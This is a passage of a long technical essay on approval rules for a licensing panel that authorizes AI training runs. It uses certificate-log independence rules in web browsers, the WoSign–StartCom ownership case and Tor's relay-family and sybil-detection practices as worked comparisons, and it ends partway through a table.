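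Under the new rule, two keyholders, H and I, can block a run, where it used to take five. They are the only keyholders outside the United States and Britain, so if both refuse, the panel cannot collect signatures from three countries. Service Y can also block a run alone, because the six keyholders who don't use it all use X.

The protection always brings these drawbacks, because a group is unable to authorize a run alone exactly when the keyholders outside it can together block one by refusing. For example, if the American and British governments cannot authorize a run by themselves, H and I must be able to block one together.

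### Why two custody services are too few

No rule can both stop each custody service from authorizing a run alone and keep the panel working after it loses either service. If the panel can approve runs without Y, it must use only keys held at X, so X can approve them alone.

The same argument applies to any two listed groups that together include every keyholder. Everyone left after the first group is lost belongs to the second, so if they can authorize a run, the second group can too. A rule can therefore meet both requirements only if no two listed groups cover the whole panel.

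If no two listed groups together cover the whole panel, a suitable rule always exists. It lets a set of keyholders authorize a run if the set includes everyone outside some listed group. No listed group can meet that test alone, because it and another listed group would then cover the panel. Smith and Stiglic attribute this condition to Hirt and Maurer, who used it to extend earlier results for systems in which fewer than half of the members cheat.

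On the example panel, X and Y are the only pair of listed groups that together include every keyholder. Moving B, E and I from X to a third service, Z, would leave each service with three keys, so any two services would hold only six. The panel could then switch to a rule requiring four signatures from at least three countries, including one from a keyholder the foundation does not fund.

No single capture point could authorize a run under this rule, because each custody service has only three keys, the US government has keys from only one country, and the foundation lacks the outside signature. No single capture point could block a run either. For example, if the US government barred A through E from signing, F, G, H and I could still approve one.

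| | 5-of-9, two services | Five keys, three countries, both services | Four keys, three countries, three services in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest captures to authorize | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fewest captures to block | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewest keyholders who can authorize | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Fewest keyholders who can block | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Achieving this required three members to change supplier as well as a change to the rule. The lower threshold also makes it easier to take over the panel by capturing keyholders one at a time. If each had an independent 10% chance of being captured, the chance of losing the panel would be 0.48%, compared with 0.089% under the 5-of-9 rule. The change makes sense only if shared dependencies are a greater danger than separate captures.

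Four signatures are also too few for decisions that could conflict, because A, B, F and H could sign one version of the safety rules while C, D, G and I signed another. *Quantum secret sharing for general access structures* gives the condition that prevents this: any two groups able to authorize something must have a member in common. If that member might be captured, the panel needs the stricter test from Cachin's example, that no three listed groups together cover everyone. Three custody services would fail this test because together they hold all nine keys. Four services could pass, for example if A and F used one, B and G another, D and I a third, and C, E and H the fourth.

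Designers can also use one list of groups that must not be able to authorize a run and another of groups whose loss must not stop the panel. They might want to prevent the American and British governments from authorizing a run together, but accept that the panel would stop if it lost both countries. To keep it running, they would have to let the remaining keyholders, H and I, approve dangerous training runs by themselves. An approval rule can satisfy both lists if and only if no group from the first list and group from the second together include every keyholder.

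### Thresholds within thresholds

Many of these rules are easier to write as nested thresholds, which require enough signatures within a group and then enough groups. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds*, a cryptobern blog post about Alpos and Cachin's research, describes an imaginary organization with 16 members and four areas of work. Each area has a leader and four other members, some of whom serve two areas. An area approves a decision if its leader and two of its other members sign, and the organization needs approval from three areas.

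Under the nested rule, 216 different groups have exactly the signatures they need to approve a decision (the post's count of 792 includes some groups with more than they need). Listing them would be impractical, but the rule itself takes only a few lines. Any two leaders can block a decision. In Alpos and Cachin's tests with up to 40 computers, checking rules in this form caused no significant slowdown.

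Sigsum, a public log that helps people detect misuse of a software publisher's signing key, uses rules of this kind. Servers called witnesses sign the current state of the log, and a policy file specifies which witnesses must have signed before a user accepts an entry. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* reproduces the policy for checking a release of the file encryption program age. The policy names one log and two witnesses, both of which must sign. The log and one witness have addresses at the same web domain, so they may have the same operator, but the policy has no field for recording a shared operator.

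In the same format, a nested rule for the panel's three custody services might look like this, after lines that give each member's public key:

```
group  service-X  2  A D G
group  service-Y  2  C F H
group  service-Z  2  B E I
group  panel      2  service-X service-Y service-Z
quorum panel
```

To authorize a run, two of the three customers must sign at each of at least two services. Four captured keys are enough if they are two pairs from different services, which is true of 27 of the 126 possible groups of four. Five are not enough if three come from one service and one from each of the others, which is true of 27 of the 126 possible groups of five.

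This rule protects the panel from any one custody service but not from the US government, which controls two keys at X and two at Z. For that, the panel would need a separate requirement about countries. TrustBloc's *Witness Policy*, the documentation for an open-source identity project, shows how to combine requirements with "AND". Its example requires proofs from at least half of each of two types of witness. But even if the panel also required signatures from three countries, the US government could still block a run, because without A to E, only service Y would have two customers left to sign.

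Approval rules that take account of which keyholders could be captured together are still uncommon. Alpos and Cachin (2022) observe that current systems for sharing cryptographic work among several parties rely on assumptions expressed only as numbers of parties.

### A different rule for emergency stops

A dangerous training run may do permanent harm, while pausing a safe one for a few days usually just costs money. Computer scientists make a related distinction between a safety guarantee, that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness guarantee, that something good eventually happens. *Distributed Security* (Xu, 2026) traces this distinction to a 1977 paper by Lamport. A panel that cares more about safety can make runs hard to start and easy to pause.

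For example, a rule could let any two keyholders pause a run for three days if they differ in country, funder and custody service. If X and Y are the only custody services, ten of the 36 possible pairs qualify, including C and I. No single capture point controls both members of such a pair, so capturing one point would not be enough to pause a run.

This rule would also give a second chance to stop a bad decision. Suppose a capturer controlled the foundation and F, and used their five keys to approve a dangerous run under the rule requiring three countries and both services. C and I could still pause it.

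The covering condition applies to pauses too. If X refused to sign, the only keyholders left would be C, F and H, who are all customers of Y, so no pair of them could pause a run. Y could prevent a pause in the same way. With B, E and I at service Z, no single capture point could cause or prevent a pause.

Two keyholders might abuse this power to delay every run. The panel could limit each keyholder to one pause per run, but it would also have to decide what happens after three days. If the run restarts automatically, a capturer only has to wait. If restarting requires a new approval from three countries, H and I can make the pause permanent.

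## How web browsers require independent certificate logs

Web browsers already enforce an approval rule that depends on who the signers are. Before a browser such as Chrome opens a secure website, it checks for signatures from at least two public logs run by different operators. The engineers behind this rule originally wanted the logs to be much more fully independent, and they argued publicly about why they could not define that kind of independence.

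### What a log promises

A website proves its identity with a certificate. A certificate authority, usually a company, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the web address. Browsers trust many authorities and will normally accept a certificate from any of them. An attacker who deceives or captures a single authority can therefore get a certificate for a bank's address and impersonate the bank.

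Google invented Certificate Transparency to expose certificates that a website's owner never requested. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs, where the owner can look for them. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate, normally within 24 hours. The authority usually embeds this promise, called a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), in the certificate.

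The browser can check the log's signature but cannot see whether the log published the certificate as promised. Hardenize, a web security firm, explains that an authority and two log operators could together create a certificate that browsers accept but the public never sees. The operators need not be willing, because a government might order them to sign or a thief might copy their keys. If the authority runs one of the logs, the attacker needs two organizations instead of three.

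The log operators are thus keyholders under a 2-of-n rule, and an attacker can pick whichever two are easiest to capture. Adding operators gives the attacker more pairs to choose from, 15 with six operators and 28 with eight. New operators help mainly against breakdowns, because with eight operators, seven would have to stop signing before browsers had no acceptable pair left.

In May 2020 Apple retired a log run by DigiCert, a large certificate authority, because someone might have compromised the log's signing key. A thief with such a key can put any date on a promise, including a date before the log's retirement. Apple and Chrome limit the damage by requiring at least one promise from a log that they still approve.

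### Chrome abandons its first definition

Chrome's early plan covered only extended-validation certificates, for which the authority also checks the organization behind the website, and required each to have promises from independent logs. Sleevi (2015) recounts in *Proposed May 2015 CT Policy Update* that a log was independent if it did "not share infrastructure or administrative access" with another log that had issued a promise for the same certificate. Chrome had not yet enforced this requirement and, as a temporary substitute, required at least one promise from a log that Google ran.

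Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, proposed keeping the substitute indefinitely and dropping the independence requirement. Nobody could say whether two logs were independent if they shared a cloud host, internet provider, legal jurisdiction or even hardware maker. Symantec, a certificate authority that also operated a log, welcomed the change because the requirement had been hard to implement.

Sigbjørn Vik of Opera, whose browser is based on Chrome's code, objected that the plan gave Google too much power. If every certificate needed Google's promise to log it, Google could stop a rival authority from issuing usable certificates by refusing to log them. Vik did not accuse Google of planning this, but he thought it was a bad principle to give one company that power.

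He also suggested requiring at least one log to be independent of the authority that issued the certificate, which authorities could confirm in their audits. He suggested that at least one log also be under a different government from the authority, counting everyone with access to the private keys. Then no single government could force an authority and its logs to make secret certificates for use on a closed national network.

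Sleevi doubted that anyone could check either requirement. Some authorities kept copies of their keys in several countries, and an authority with no financial tie to a log had no document to prove it. He asked whether two logs would be independent if they were run by different holding companies with the same board, or if their owners were married to each other. He also thought that coercing a log was less attractive than it looked, because nobody could be sure that the false promise would stay secret, and its exposure would put an end to the log.

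By late 2016 Chrome required one promise from a Google log and one from a log outside Google. Sleevi's main defence of relying on Google was that a government able to coerce Google's log could also order Google to put a backdoor in Chrome, so Chrome's users had to trust Google anyway. This is a good argument for Chrome, but it does not apply to people who chose a different browser.

It also applies to AI chips. If a chip's maker could already build in a way around the licensing panel, requiring the maker's signature on each licence would not require the public to trust anyone new. But it would give the maker a veto, which was Vik's complaint about Google.

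### A list of governments for every log

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had to choose its own rule. *Log diversity requirements for Mozilla* (Markham, 2016) set out six options for discussion.

| Option | Main difficulty raised |
|---|---|
| No rule, since authorities already follow Chrome's | An attacker who targets only Firefox users can ignore Chrome's rule |
| One Google log and one other | Mozilla would be forcing authorities to use a competitor's service |
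| Logs with different operators | Companies can hide who controls them |
| One Mozilla log and one other | Mozilla would have to run several logs, and every browser might demand its own |
| Logs in different countries | Markham thought that people who proposed this really meant the next option |
| No single government able to coerce all the logs | Operators may not know, or may not be free to reveal, which governments have power over them |

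Under the last option, each operator would list the countries whose governments could compel it to hand over its key. A French company with a data centre in Spain might list France and Spain, while an American company with data centres only in the United States might list just that country. Firefox would reject a certificate if any one country appeared on the lists of all the log operators vouching for it.

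The French and American logs would therefore be an acceptable pair. A third log, run by an American company with a data centre in Spain, could not pair with either, because it shares Spain with the French log and the United States with the American one. But all three logs together would pass, since no country is on all three lists.

Sleevi asked whether a company could name every jurisdiction it was subject to. A government might apply an old law in a new way, or forbid the company to disclose this. Markham replied that operators would write their lists in good faith before anyone pressured them, and could later add countries but not remove them. This addresses gag orders issued after the list is written, but not laws that nobody expected to apply to the log.

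Eran Messeri, who was building log checks for Chrome, agreed that the lists would protect better against coercion than a rule about operators. But he thought they would be a lot of work for everyone, and that the effort would achieve more if it went into catching logs that failed to meet their commitments. Andrew Ayer, another participant, preferred to copy Chrome's rule because it was easy to enforce and Mozilla needed something only until such checks were ready. Markham replied that temporary measures tend to last.

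Ayer also suggested that Mozilla approve pairs of operators. Mozilla would start by approving Google's pairing with every other operator, and would examine any other pair only if an authority asked to use it. Markham thought the number of pairs would become unmanageable. He preferred to name the logs that seemed to have a common owner and let the owners dispute it.

Matt Palmer objected for a different reason. As he recalled, certificate authorities had more often gone wrong through break-ins and eagerness to please customers than through court orders. If the lists had to cover every government able to break into a log, they would all be long. This is a fair warning against relying on the lists alone, but borders don't limit hackers as they do courts, and a list of legal powers can still be useful for judging the risk of legal compulsion.

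Mozilla's proposal would also be hard for the example panel to meet. Suppose the panel's threshold stays at five, each key has a list of governments, and custody service X is American. The United States would then be on every list except those of F and H, so every approval would need one of those two. F and H could together block any run, and because both use service Y, Y alone could do the same. Keyholders would also have a reason to keep their lists short, since a keyholder who honestly added another country could use her signature in fewer combinations.

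### Four ways in which logs can differ

People who ran or relied on the logs discussed the question again in February 2017. They agreed that promises should come from diverse logs and distinguished four kinds of diversity, according to *Log diversity requirements group at the CT policy days* (Messeri, 2017).

| What should differ | Danger | Suggested check | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
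| Company | Compulsion, incompetence | Have a few operators prove their independence with documents, or accept each operator's word and react if it proves false | The notes give no method |
| Governments with power over the log | Compulsion | Look up the headquarters and ask where the equipment is | Headquarters yes; equipment is hard to hide completely |
| Software | Errors, break-ins | Ask which program the log runs | Hardly, because all logs have to answer requests in much the same way |
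| Infrastructure, including the staff with access to it | Compulsion, outages | Ask, then judge what counts as similar | To some extent |

The table improves on the 2015 definition because it lets two logs be independent in some ways but not others. They might have different companies and software but share a government, and a browser could decide which of these matters most. The group did not settle what to do when an operator's circumstances change or how to detect an operator who lies.

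### Two entries on Google's list

Chrome extended its logging requirement to all new certificates in May 2018, and Apple introduced one that October. Wilson (2021), in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*, announced that for certificates issued from 21 April 2021, the promises had to come from at least two operators. Wilson described this as a partial answer to the risk.

Chrome followed a year later. Ristić (2022) explains in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* that certificates issued from 15 April 2022 no longer needed a promise from Google. The browsers' current rules for promises embedded in certificates are nearly identical.

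| Browser maker | Promises needed | Different operators | Which logs count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Chrome) | 2 for certificates lasting up to 180 days, 3 for longer ones | At least 2 | Those on Google's list |
| Apple | The same | At least 2 | Those on Apple's list |
| Mozilla (Firefox) | The same | At least 2 | Those on Google's list, unless Mozilla disqualifies one |

Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, two log operators count as different if they have separate entries in Chrome's list of logs, even if they share a country, cloud host, software or shareholders. If a log changes operators, Chrome can record the previous one and attribute each of the log's promises to whoever ran it at the time.

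How an operator gets a separate entry therefore matters. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* treats an organization's application to run its first log as an assertion that it is organizationally independent of all existing operators. The organization must tell Google as soon as possible if this changes. After an organization applies, Google tests whether the log is available and consistent. This process closely resembles the 2017 suggestion to accept an operator's word and react if it proves false.

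Apple likewise requires logs to be available 99% of the time and to show everyone the same records. Its published requirements don't cover ownership, so two logs with the same owner could both pass every technical test.

Mozilla has no application process of its own for log operators, and *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) directs them to Google's program. In 2016, Markham did not want Mozilla to require certificate authorities to use a Google service. Firefox now accepts certificates that are not in any Google log, but Mozilla relies on Google to decide which logs are recognized and which count as separate.

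Google's list is thus a capture point for both browsers. Someone who could add two false operators to it would not need to capture any real ones, although Mozilla could still reject them. The list can also be a common cause of accidental failures. In a talk about software that misuses it, DeBlasio, an engineering manager on Chrome's security team, describes how Android apps from companies such as McDonald's and UPS crashed on opening for tens of millions of users.

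Chrome also stops requiring log promises if it has not received a fresh copy of the list for 70 days. This keeps an outdated browser working when new logs replace the ones it knows. But an attacker who could block one person's updates for that long would no longer need a promise from any log. An AI chip with an expiring licence instead stops working when messages fail to arrive, which makes forbidden runs harder but can also interrupt legitimate ones.

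### Who runs the logs now

When Cloudflare, an internet services company, introduced a newer design for its logs, it counted only six log operators, including itself. It attributed the small number to strict technical demands and warned that losing one or two logs would make the system unstable. The newer designs are cheaper to run, and by 2026 at least eight organizations had logs in use: Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo, Let's Encrypt, TrustAsia, Geomys and IPng Networks.

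Five of the eight log operators (Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt) have their headquarters in the United States. TrustAsia is Chinese and IPng Networks is Swiss. Ten of the 28 possible pairs are therefore entirely American, and the two-operator rule accepts all of them. If the US government could compel log operators to sign, it could satisfy the rule with American operators alone.

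Most large authorities use few of these logs. In *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, Valsorda (2026) counted the promises in newly issued certificates. Let's Encrypt was the only authority that spread its certificates evenly among the usable logs. DigiCert and Sectigo each used only Google's logs and their own. GoDaddy used logs from Google, DigiCert and Cloudflare.

All of these combinations satisfy the current rule, but they would fail Mozilla's jurisdiction test if American law reaches the four companies. One of the two vouching operators is often the authority itself, so a hidden certificate from DigiCert would need only one other company to cooperate. But an attacker does not have to use an authority's usual logs, so changing that usual choice would make the system more resistant to outages without making a false certificate harder to obtain.

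Certificate authorities can also keep using the same logs after a browser's rules change. In the discussion of Valsorda's figures, Google's certificate authority said that its software for submitting certificates was still designed around the requirement for a Google log, four years after Chrome had dropped it. Sectigo said it had always kept a fixed list of logs by hand and normally changed it only when a log had problems.

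Hosting is harder to survey because the browsers' rules do not depend on it. *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025) describes how Cloudflare built its newer logs to run on its own platform. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* names the three people who operate its logs. Most suppliers of a licensing panel would probably not volunteer that much information.

Software is a clearer case of shared dependence. Most logs with the newer design run one of two free programs, Sunlight or TesseraCT, according to *Static CT Logs* (Vasily, 2026). Let's Encrypt's current logs all use Sunlight. Cloudflare wrote a third program, but in March 2026 Chrome was rejecting the logs that ran it because of unexplained outages. IPng Networks runs separate logs on Sunlight and TesseraCT, so an error in one program need not stop the logs that run the other. Under the browsers' rule, two companies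 that both run Sunlight would still count as independent, though one flaw in the program might expose both their keys.

### Checking whether logs keep their promises

Google could stop requiring one of its own logs because Chrome had begun to check logs' promises after the fact. Since March 2021, Chrome has sampled the promises its users encounter and checked whether the certificates appear in the logs, a process called SCT auditing. If a certificate is missing, the log's signature on the promise proves that the log broke it.

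The check goes through Google's servers, partly because the logs were not designed to handle so many requests. The check also raises a privacy problem, because reporting a certificate reveals which website someone visited. Hardenize reported that auditing would therefore begin only with users who already shared browsing information with Google. In an October 2025 talk, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, Acer still lists auditing as one source of reports about misbehaving logs.

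Auditing makes independence less important because even two colluding operators risk exposure. The risk depends on how widely they use the false certificate. Suppose Chrome audits one connection in 10,000 (an invented figure). It would almost certainly detect a false certificate used in 100,000 connections. It would have about a 10% chance of detecting one used in 1,000 connections, and a 0.5% chance of detecting one used to spy on a single journalist over 50 connections. If the journalist does not share data with Google, the chance may be zero.

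Exposure also deters some attackers much more than others. An operator that wants to stay in business has a lot to lose, since browsers would drop its logs. A thief who has copied the key loses only the key, and a government may not mind ruining a foreign company's log after it has read the messages it wanted.

A licensing panel could strengthen auditing by requiring every licence to appear in a public record for, say, three days before a chip accepts it. Keyholders A, B, D, E, G and I could then each check the record for signatures they had never given, and find out in time to stop the run that service X had signed for them. Without the delay, the record would only help them discover afterwards who had approved the run.

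### WoSign's hidden purchase of StartCom

While browser makers were debating how to define a common owner, the Chinese certificate authority WoSign secretly bought StartCom, an Israeli one. Markham (2016) traced the purchase in *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom*. In August 2015, two new companies named StartCom CA Ltd appeared, one in Hong Kong and one in Britain. Around 1 November, StartCom's 15 shareholders transferred all their shares to the British company. WoSign owned the Hong Kong company, which owned the British one.

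Mozilla required certificate authorities to report a change of ownership, but neither WoSign nor StartCom did. When Mozilla asked in February 2016, WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, denied that StartCom's legal ownership had changed, although he was by then the sole director of StartCom's Israeli company. In September he still described the two companies as independent. After Markham published the findings, Wang replied that the transaction was not yet complete.

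Anyone who knew where to look could have found the documents in public company registers. The certificates held clues too. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* describes how StartCom closed its website for an upgrade on 18 December 2015. Afterwards, its serial numbers had the same odd pattern as WoSign's, with a first digit always between 1 and 6. StartCom's quiet days also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

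After the sale, WoSign and StartCom both voted on the same seven ballots in the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets rules for certificate authorities, even though the forum allows only one vote per corporate group. Neither company's vote decided a result. They also supplied both endorsements for one of the ballots, so its two apparently separate supporters belonged to the same corporate group.

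Both companies also ran logs. *Add StartCom log to list of known CT Logs* (Smith, 2016) added StartCom's log to Chrome in August 2016, nearly ten months after the sale, because the log had passed 90 days of monitoring. The log list for one version of Chrome (Chromium, 2016) has the WoSign and StartCom logs next to each other as separate qualifying logs. Google had once refused WoSign's log, but only because it was offline too often.

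If today's two-operator rule had applied, WoSign could have issued a certificate and supplied both promises itself. Chrome's cruder requirement that one promise come from a Google log would have prevented that, which supports Ayer's preference for a simple rule. There is no sign that WoSign misused the logs this way. Palmer cited the case in the Mozilla debate as a reason to doubt that anyone would notice a change of control before it did damage.

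WoSign and StartCom lost browser trust because of other misconduct. Mozilla concluded that WoSign had backdated about 60 certificates to get around a ban on an outdated signature method. In six of them, the logs' promises were dated 10 to 28 days after the certificates themselves. WoSign admitted wrongly issuing those six but blamed delays and a software error. In October, Whalley (2016) announced in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* that Chrome would stop trusting both authorities.

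Mozilla offered StartCom an earlier chance to reapply if it could prove that WoSign controlled neither its people nor its code. That test is better than checking for a separate company name, but it leaves out shareholders. WoSign's largest shareholder was the Chinese company Qihoo 360, and Sleevi (2016), in *StartCom & Qihoo Incidents*, asked whether to treat StartCom as independent, as a subsidiary of Qihoo or as a subsidiary of WoSign. Even if StartCom had separated completely from WoSign, both authorities might still have had the same owner.

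### Checks from distant parts of the internet

Certificate authorities face a narrower problem of independence when they check that an applicant controls a web address. The authority usually looks for a file or record that only the controller of the address could have put there. An attacker can pass this check by diverting the authority's traffic to his own server. Such diversions often affect only part of the internet, so the CA/Browser Forum now requires authorities to repeat the check from several distant places.

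Under the forum's Baseline Requirements, authorities have needed at least four remote locations in addition to their main one since June 2026, and will need five from 15 December. The locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart, and those that confirm the result must lie in at least two of the five regions served by the registries that allocate internet addresses. With four or five remote locations, only one may fail to confirm.

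This rule was easier to write than a rule about independent logs because it deals with one kind of attack and relies on a distance that an auditor can measure. It does not protect against the authority itself, which controls all the checks. An authority can also rent every location from one cloud company, which could then falsify the results of every check.

A licensing panel could use this method to protect the documents it reads. If its nine members each downloaded a developer's safety report over a separate connection and compared copies, they would notice if someone had altered one in transit, but not if the developer had sent them all the same false report.

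## How Tor avoids relays under common control

Tor is a free network that hides which websites people visit. Its software sends each user's traffic through three computers, called relays, and tries not to pick two run by the same operator. These relays belong to strangers, whereas a certificate authority picks the places from which it checks a web address and so can measure how far apart they are. Tor had 10,322 relays at the start of December 2026, according to nothingtohide.nl's *Tor Network Health Dashboard*.

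### What each relay knows

The three relays form a circuit. The user's software encrypts her traffic in three layers, and each relay removes one. The first relay's operator can see the user's internet address but not which website she is visiting, although the operator can sometimes guess it from the pattern of the traffic. The last relay's operator can see the website but not who the user is. The middle relay's operator can see only the two neighbouring relays.

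Someone who watches both ends of a circuit can link the user to the website without breaking any encryption. Tor forwards traffic quickly to keep browsing usable, so a burst of data that enters at one end comes out at the other a moment later. An observer can usually match the two by comparing their timing and size. The Register (2015) reported that researchers at Princeton concluded an observer needs only one direction of the traffic at each end, even if it contains only the short acknowledgements that computers send when they receive data.

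The first and last relays are therefore like two keyholders under a 2-of-2 rule, where the action to prevent is identifying the user. Tor Project's *Path selection and constraints* sets out how the software chooses them. It picks the last relay, then the first, then the middle one, and favours relays with more bandwidth. With some exceptions, a circuit never contains:

- the same relay twice
- two relays from one declared family, meaning relays that share an operator
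- two relays whose addresses begin with the same 16 bits (a /16 range, which holds 65,536 addresses)

The address rule is a rough test for shared hosting, since neighbouring addresses often belong to one company. Users also keep the same few first relays for weeks or months. If they chose a new first relay for every circuit, they would eventually choose a hostile one.

### How operators declare their relays

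Tor's relay families date from 2004. *Happy Families* (nickm, 2025) explains that under the original system, two relays belong to the same family only if each lists the other. If one listing were enough, an attacker's relay could claim every honest relay as family. Any circuit that included the attacker's relay would then have to avoid all the honest ones, so only the attacker's other relays could complete it.

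Because each relay had to list all the others in its family, the total number of entries grew with the square of the family's size. A family of 348 relays needed 348 × 347 = 120,756 entries, and adding one more relay meant changing the settings of all the others. By May 2025, family lists made up about 85% of the uncompressed size of the short relay descriptions that Tor's software downloads.

Tor's developers introduced a replacement that year. The operator creates a family key and uses it to sign a certificate for each relay. The relay then includes the certificate in a description that it signs with its own key, so neither side can declare the link alone. Mathewson (2020), in *Better performance and usability for the MyFamily option (v2)*, points out that someone who stole the family key could claim membership, but the operator could then switch to a new key.

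At the start of December 2026, 4,903 relays had a certificate and 5,383 did not. The share with a certificate was 48%, up from 45% on 5 November according to a second *Tor Network Health Dashboard*. Many of the relays without one may not need it because their operator runs only one relay.

The Tor Project tells operators that they must still keep the old lists as well, until everyone's software can read certificates. In March, nusenu (2026), a security researcher who also runs relays, warned that some operators had become too large for the old lists, which put people with older software at risk.

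### What a declaration can and cannot do

Mathewson's design keeps the declaration of common control voluntary, so an operator who wants to spy on users can omit it. Such an operator can also avoid placing relays in the same address range, as Perry (2025) notes in *Relaxing Path Restrictions in Arti*. The family and address rules therefore mainly keep an honest operator's relays out of the same circuit.

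Declaring a family is still useful, because honest operators can be captured. In October 2026 the operator prsv.ch had a declared family of 348 relays. According to nothingtohide.nl, they had 10.81% of the weight that Tor's software uses to choose first relays and 1.19% of the weight for last relays. If the software ignored families, about 0.13% of circuits, or one in 780, would begin and end with prsv.ch. Because of the declaration, a thief or a court that took over all 348 relays would normally not see both ends of any circuit. Whoever took them over could delete the declaration, but anyone could notice the change in Tor's public records.

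A register of keyholders' dependencies would likewise help a panel separate honest members who share a supplier, but it would not reveal dependencies that a member lied about.

### KAX17

The best-documented group that did not disclose which relays it ran is KAX17, which nusenu noticed in 2019 and traced back to 2017. At its peak it ran more than 900 relays, when Tor had 9,000 to 10,000 in total, according to The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays*. The group's relays listed no contact details and were spread over more than 50 separately run networks, so the address rule would have done little to keep them out of the same circuit.

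At one point a user had a 16% chance of getting a KAX17 relay as her first relay and a 35% chance of getting one as her middle relay. The chance of getting one as her last relay was up to 5%. KAX17 would therefore have run both the first and last relays in at most 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.8% of circuits, and only if the two peaks coincided.

For an individual user, the 0.8% figure is misleading because the risk is unevenly distributed. If each user keeps one first relay, 84% of users are safe from KAX17 until that relay changes. The other 16% have a KAX17 first relay, and one in 20 of their circuits also has a KAX17 relay at the far end. After 50 circuits, there is a 92% chance that KAX17 has seen both ends of at least one of them.

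Nobody has shown that KAX17 used its relays to attack Tor users. Gizmodo quotes nusenu as having "no evidence" of attacks, only that the group was able to carry them out. Most hostile operators want to run last relays, where they can alter traffic or steal payments, but KAX17 mainly ran first and middle ones. The researcher Neal Krawetz told The Record that controlling a large share of those can help an operator locate hidden services, which are websites that conceal their own address inside Tor.

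KAX17 was probably not an academic experiment either. As nusenu pointed out, research projects usually run fewer than 100 relays, on one or two networks and for a limited time. They also don't resist removal, but someone used an email address listed on some early KAX17 relays to join a Tor mailing list and argue against removing the group's relays.

### Finding a group that does not declare itself

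Tor's staff missed the clues for a long time. *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network* (gk, 2022) recounts that in December 2020 they noticed dozens of relays joining at exactly midnight on the first of each month and then slowly disappearing, and suspected a bug in Tor's code. In September 2021 they had a batch of undeclared relays removed, but similar ones kept replacing them. An anonymous user's tip at the end of October led them to KAX17. Both patterns stopped once the staff were watching KAX17 closely, so gk thinks the same operator was probably responsible for both.

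According to gk, the failure happened mainly because Tor was not organized to do this work and lacked the resources for it. Distrust between volunteers, staff and the people who approve removals also slowed the work.

Douceur showed that one participant can always invent extra identities unless an authority checks them. Tor has no such authority, partly because many volunteers want to run relays anonymously, so investigators have to look for relays that behave alike. *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (2016) describes sybilhunter, a program that does this with archived records going back to 2007.

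One of its methods measures how many relays join or leave from one hour to the next, because an operator with many relays tends to start them together. A simpler script that the Tor Project already used raised an alarm whenever 50 or more new relays appeared in an hour, compared with a median of six. Over nine years of records, the script raised 47 alarms that all seemed worth investigating, but nobody knows how many groups of relays it missed.

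Another method records each relay as online or offline every hour and groups those with similar histories. If 40 relays in ten countries all restart within the same hour every time, one person may be updating them. Sybilhunter also compares settings such as names and port numbers, so it can search for relays that resemble one already known to be hostile. A separate scan between August 2014 and January 2016 found 251 exit relays (the last relay in a connection) that tampered with traffic, and the Tor Project blocked them.

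These methods all rely on the operator being a little lazy, as did the work on hidden VPN owners. Sybilhunter works only when the relays' settings or uptime are similar. Someone who gave each relay its own settings and restart times, and added them one at a time, would be much harder to catch. Resemblance is also only a reason to investigate, because an honest operator may have forgotten to declare a family. The Tor Project's newer monitoring tools therefore alert staff and leave the decision to people, according to 7ASecurity's *Privacy Impact Report* (2024).

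### Who decides which relays to remove

Tor's staff can only recommend a removal. The decision belongs to the directory authorities, servers that trusted volunteers mostly run and that vote every hour on the list of relays for everyone to use. A relay comes off the list only if a majority agrees. nothingtohide.nl's *Directory Authorities by Network Health* shows nine voting authorities in October 2026:

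| Country | Voting authorities |
|---|---|
| United States | bastet, faravahar, moria1 |
| Germany | dannenberg, gabelmoo |
| Netherlands | dizum |
| Canada | longclaw |
| Sweden | maatuska |
| Austria | tor26 |

A tenth server, Serge, is the authority for bridges (Georg, 2021, in *Question about authority nodes*). Bridges are unlisted relays for people whose governments block Tor. Serge does not vote on the main list.

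Tor uses the same 5-of-9 rule as the example panel, but its voting authorities are better spread across countries. No country hosts five of them, so a capturer working through governments would need at least two, the American and the German. With five votes he could protect his own relays from removal, or vote honest ones off the list until his own made up most of the network.

The authorities may be less independent than they appear in the table. It shows where the servers are, but an operator could live in another country or hold a passport from one. All nine authorities also run versions of the same program, so one error could affect them all. The Tor Project lists one authority's operator, Linus Nordberg, as a member of its system administration team, so recommending and deciding are not completely separate jobs.

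### Observers who run no relays

These precautions cover only the relays, but a user's traffic also crosses networks that Tor does not control, both on the way to the first relay and between the last relay and the website. The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems, that belong to internet providers, companies and universities. A network that carries the traffic on both stretches can link the user to the website without running any relays.

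In *Location Diversity in Anonymity Networks* (2004), Feamster and Dingledine estimated how often a single network would carry traffic both between the user and the first relay and between the last relay and the website. Tor had only 35 relays at the time. They mapped the likely routes between American home connections and popular American websites, then picked 10,000 random pairs of first and last relays. For most combinations of user and website, a single network carried both stretches between 10% and 30% of the time, and it was always one of the large backbone providers.

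The risk was about 7% for one home provider's customers visiting Google, but 100% for AOL customers visiting CNN. AOL and CNN belonged to the same corporate group, so no choice of relays could have lowered the risk for those users.

Feamster and Dingledine also found that comparing addresses gives a false sense of security. Mixmaster, an older system for anonymous email, had five pairs of relays that shared a network. In three of those pairs, the addresses differed even in their first eight bits, so a /16 rule would have treated the two relays as independent.

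These early figures describe a tiny network on one day and are based on the assumption that any provider might spy, but only alone. In *Users Get Routed* (2013), Johnson, Wacek and colleagues simulated individual users browsing the web, chatting or sharing files over several months. They used records of the real network, which then had about 3,000 relays. They tested one observer who ran relays and another who controlled part of the internet. For the second, they placed users with five providers, four German and one Italian.

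| Observer | Users | Chance of linking at least one connection |
|---|---|---|
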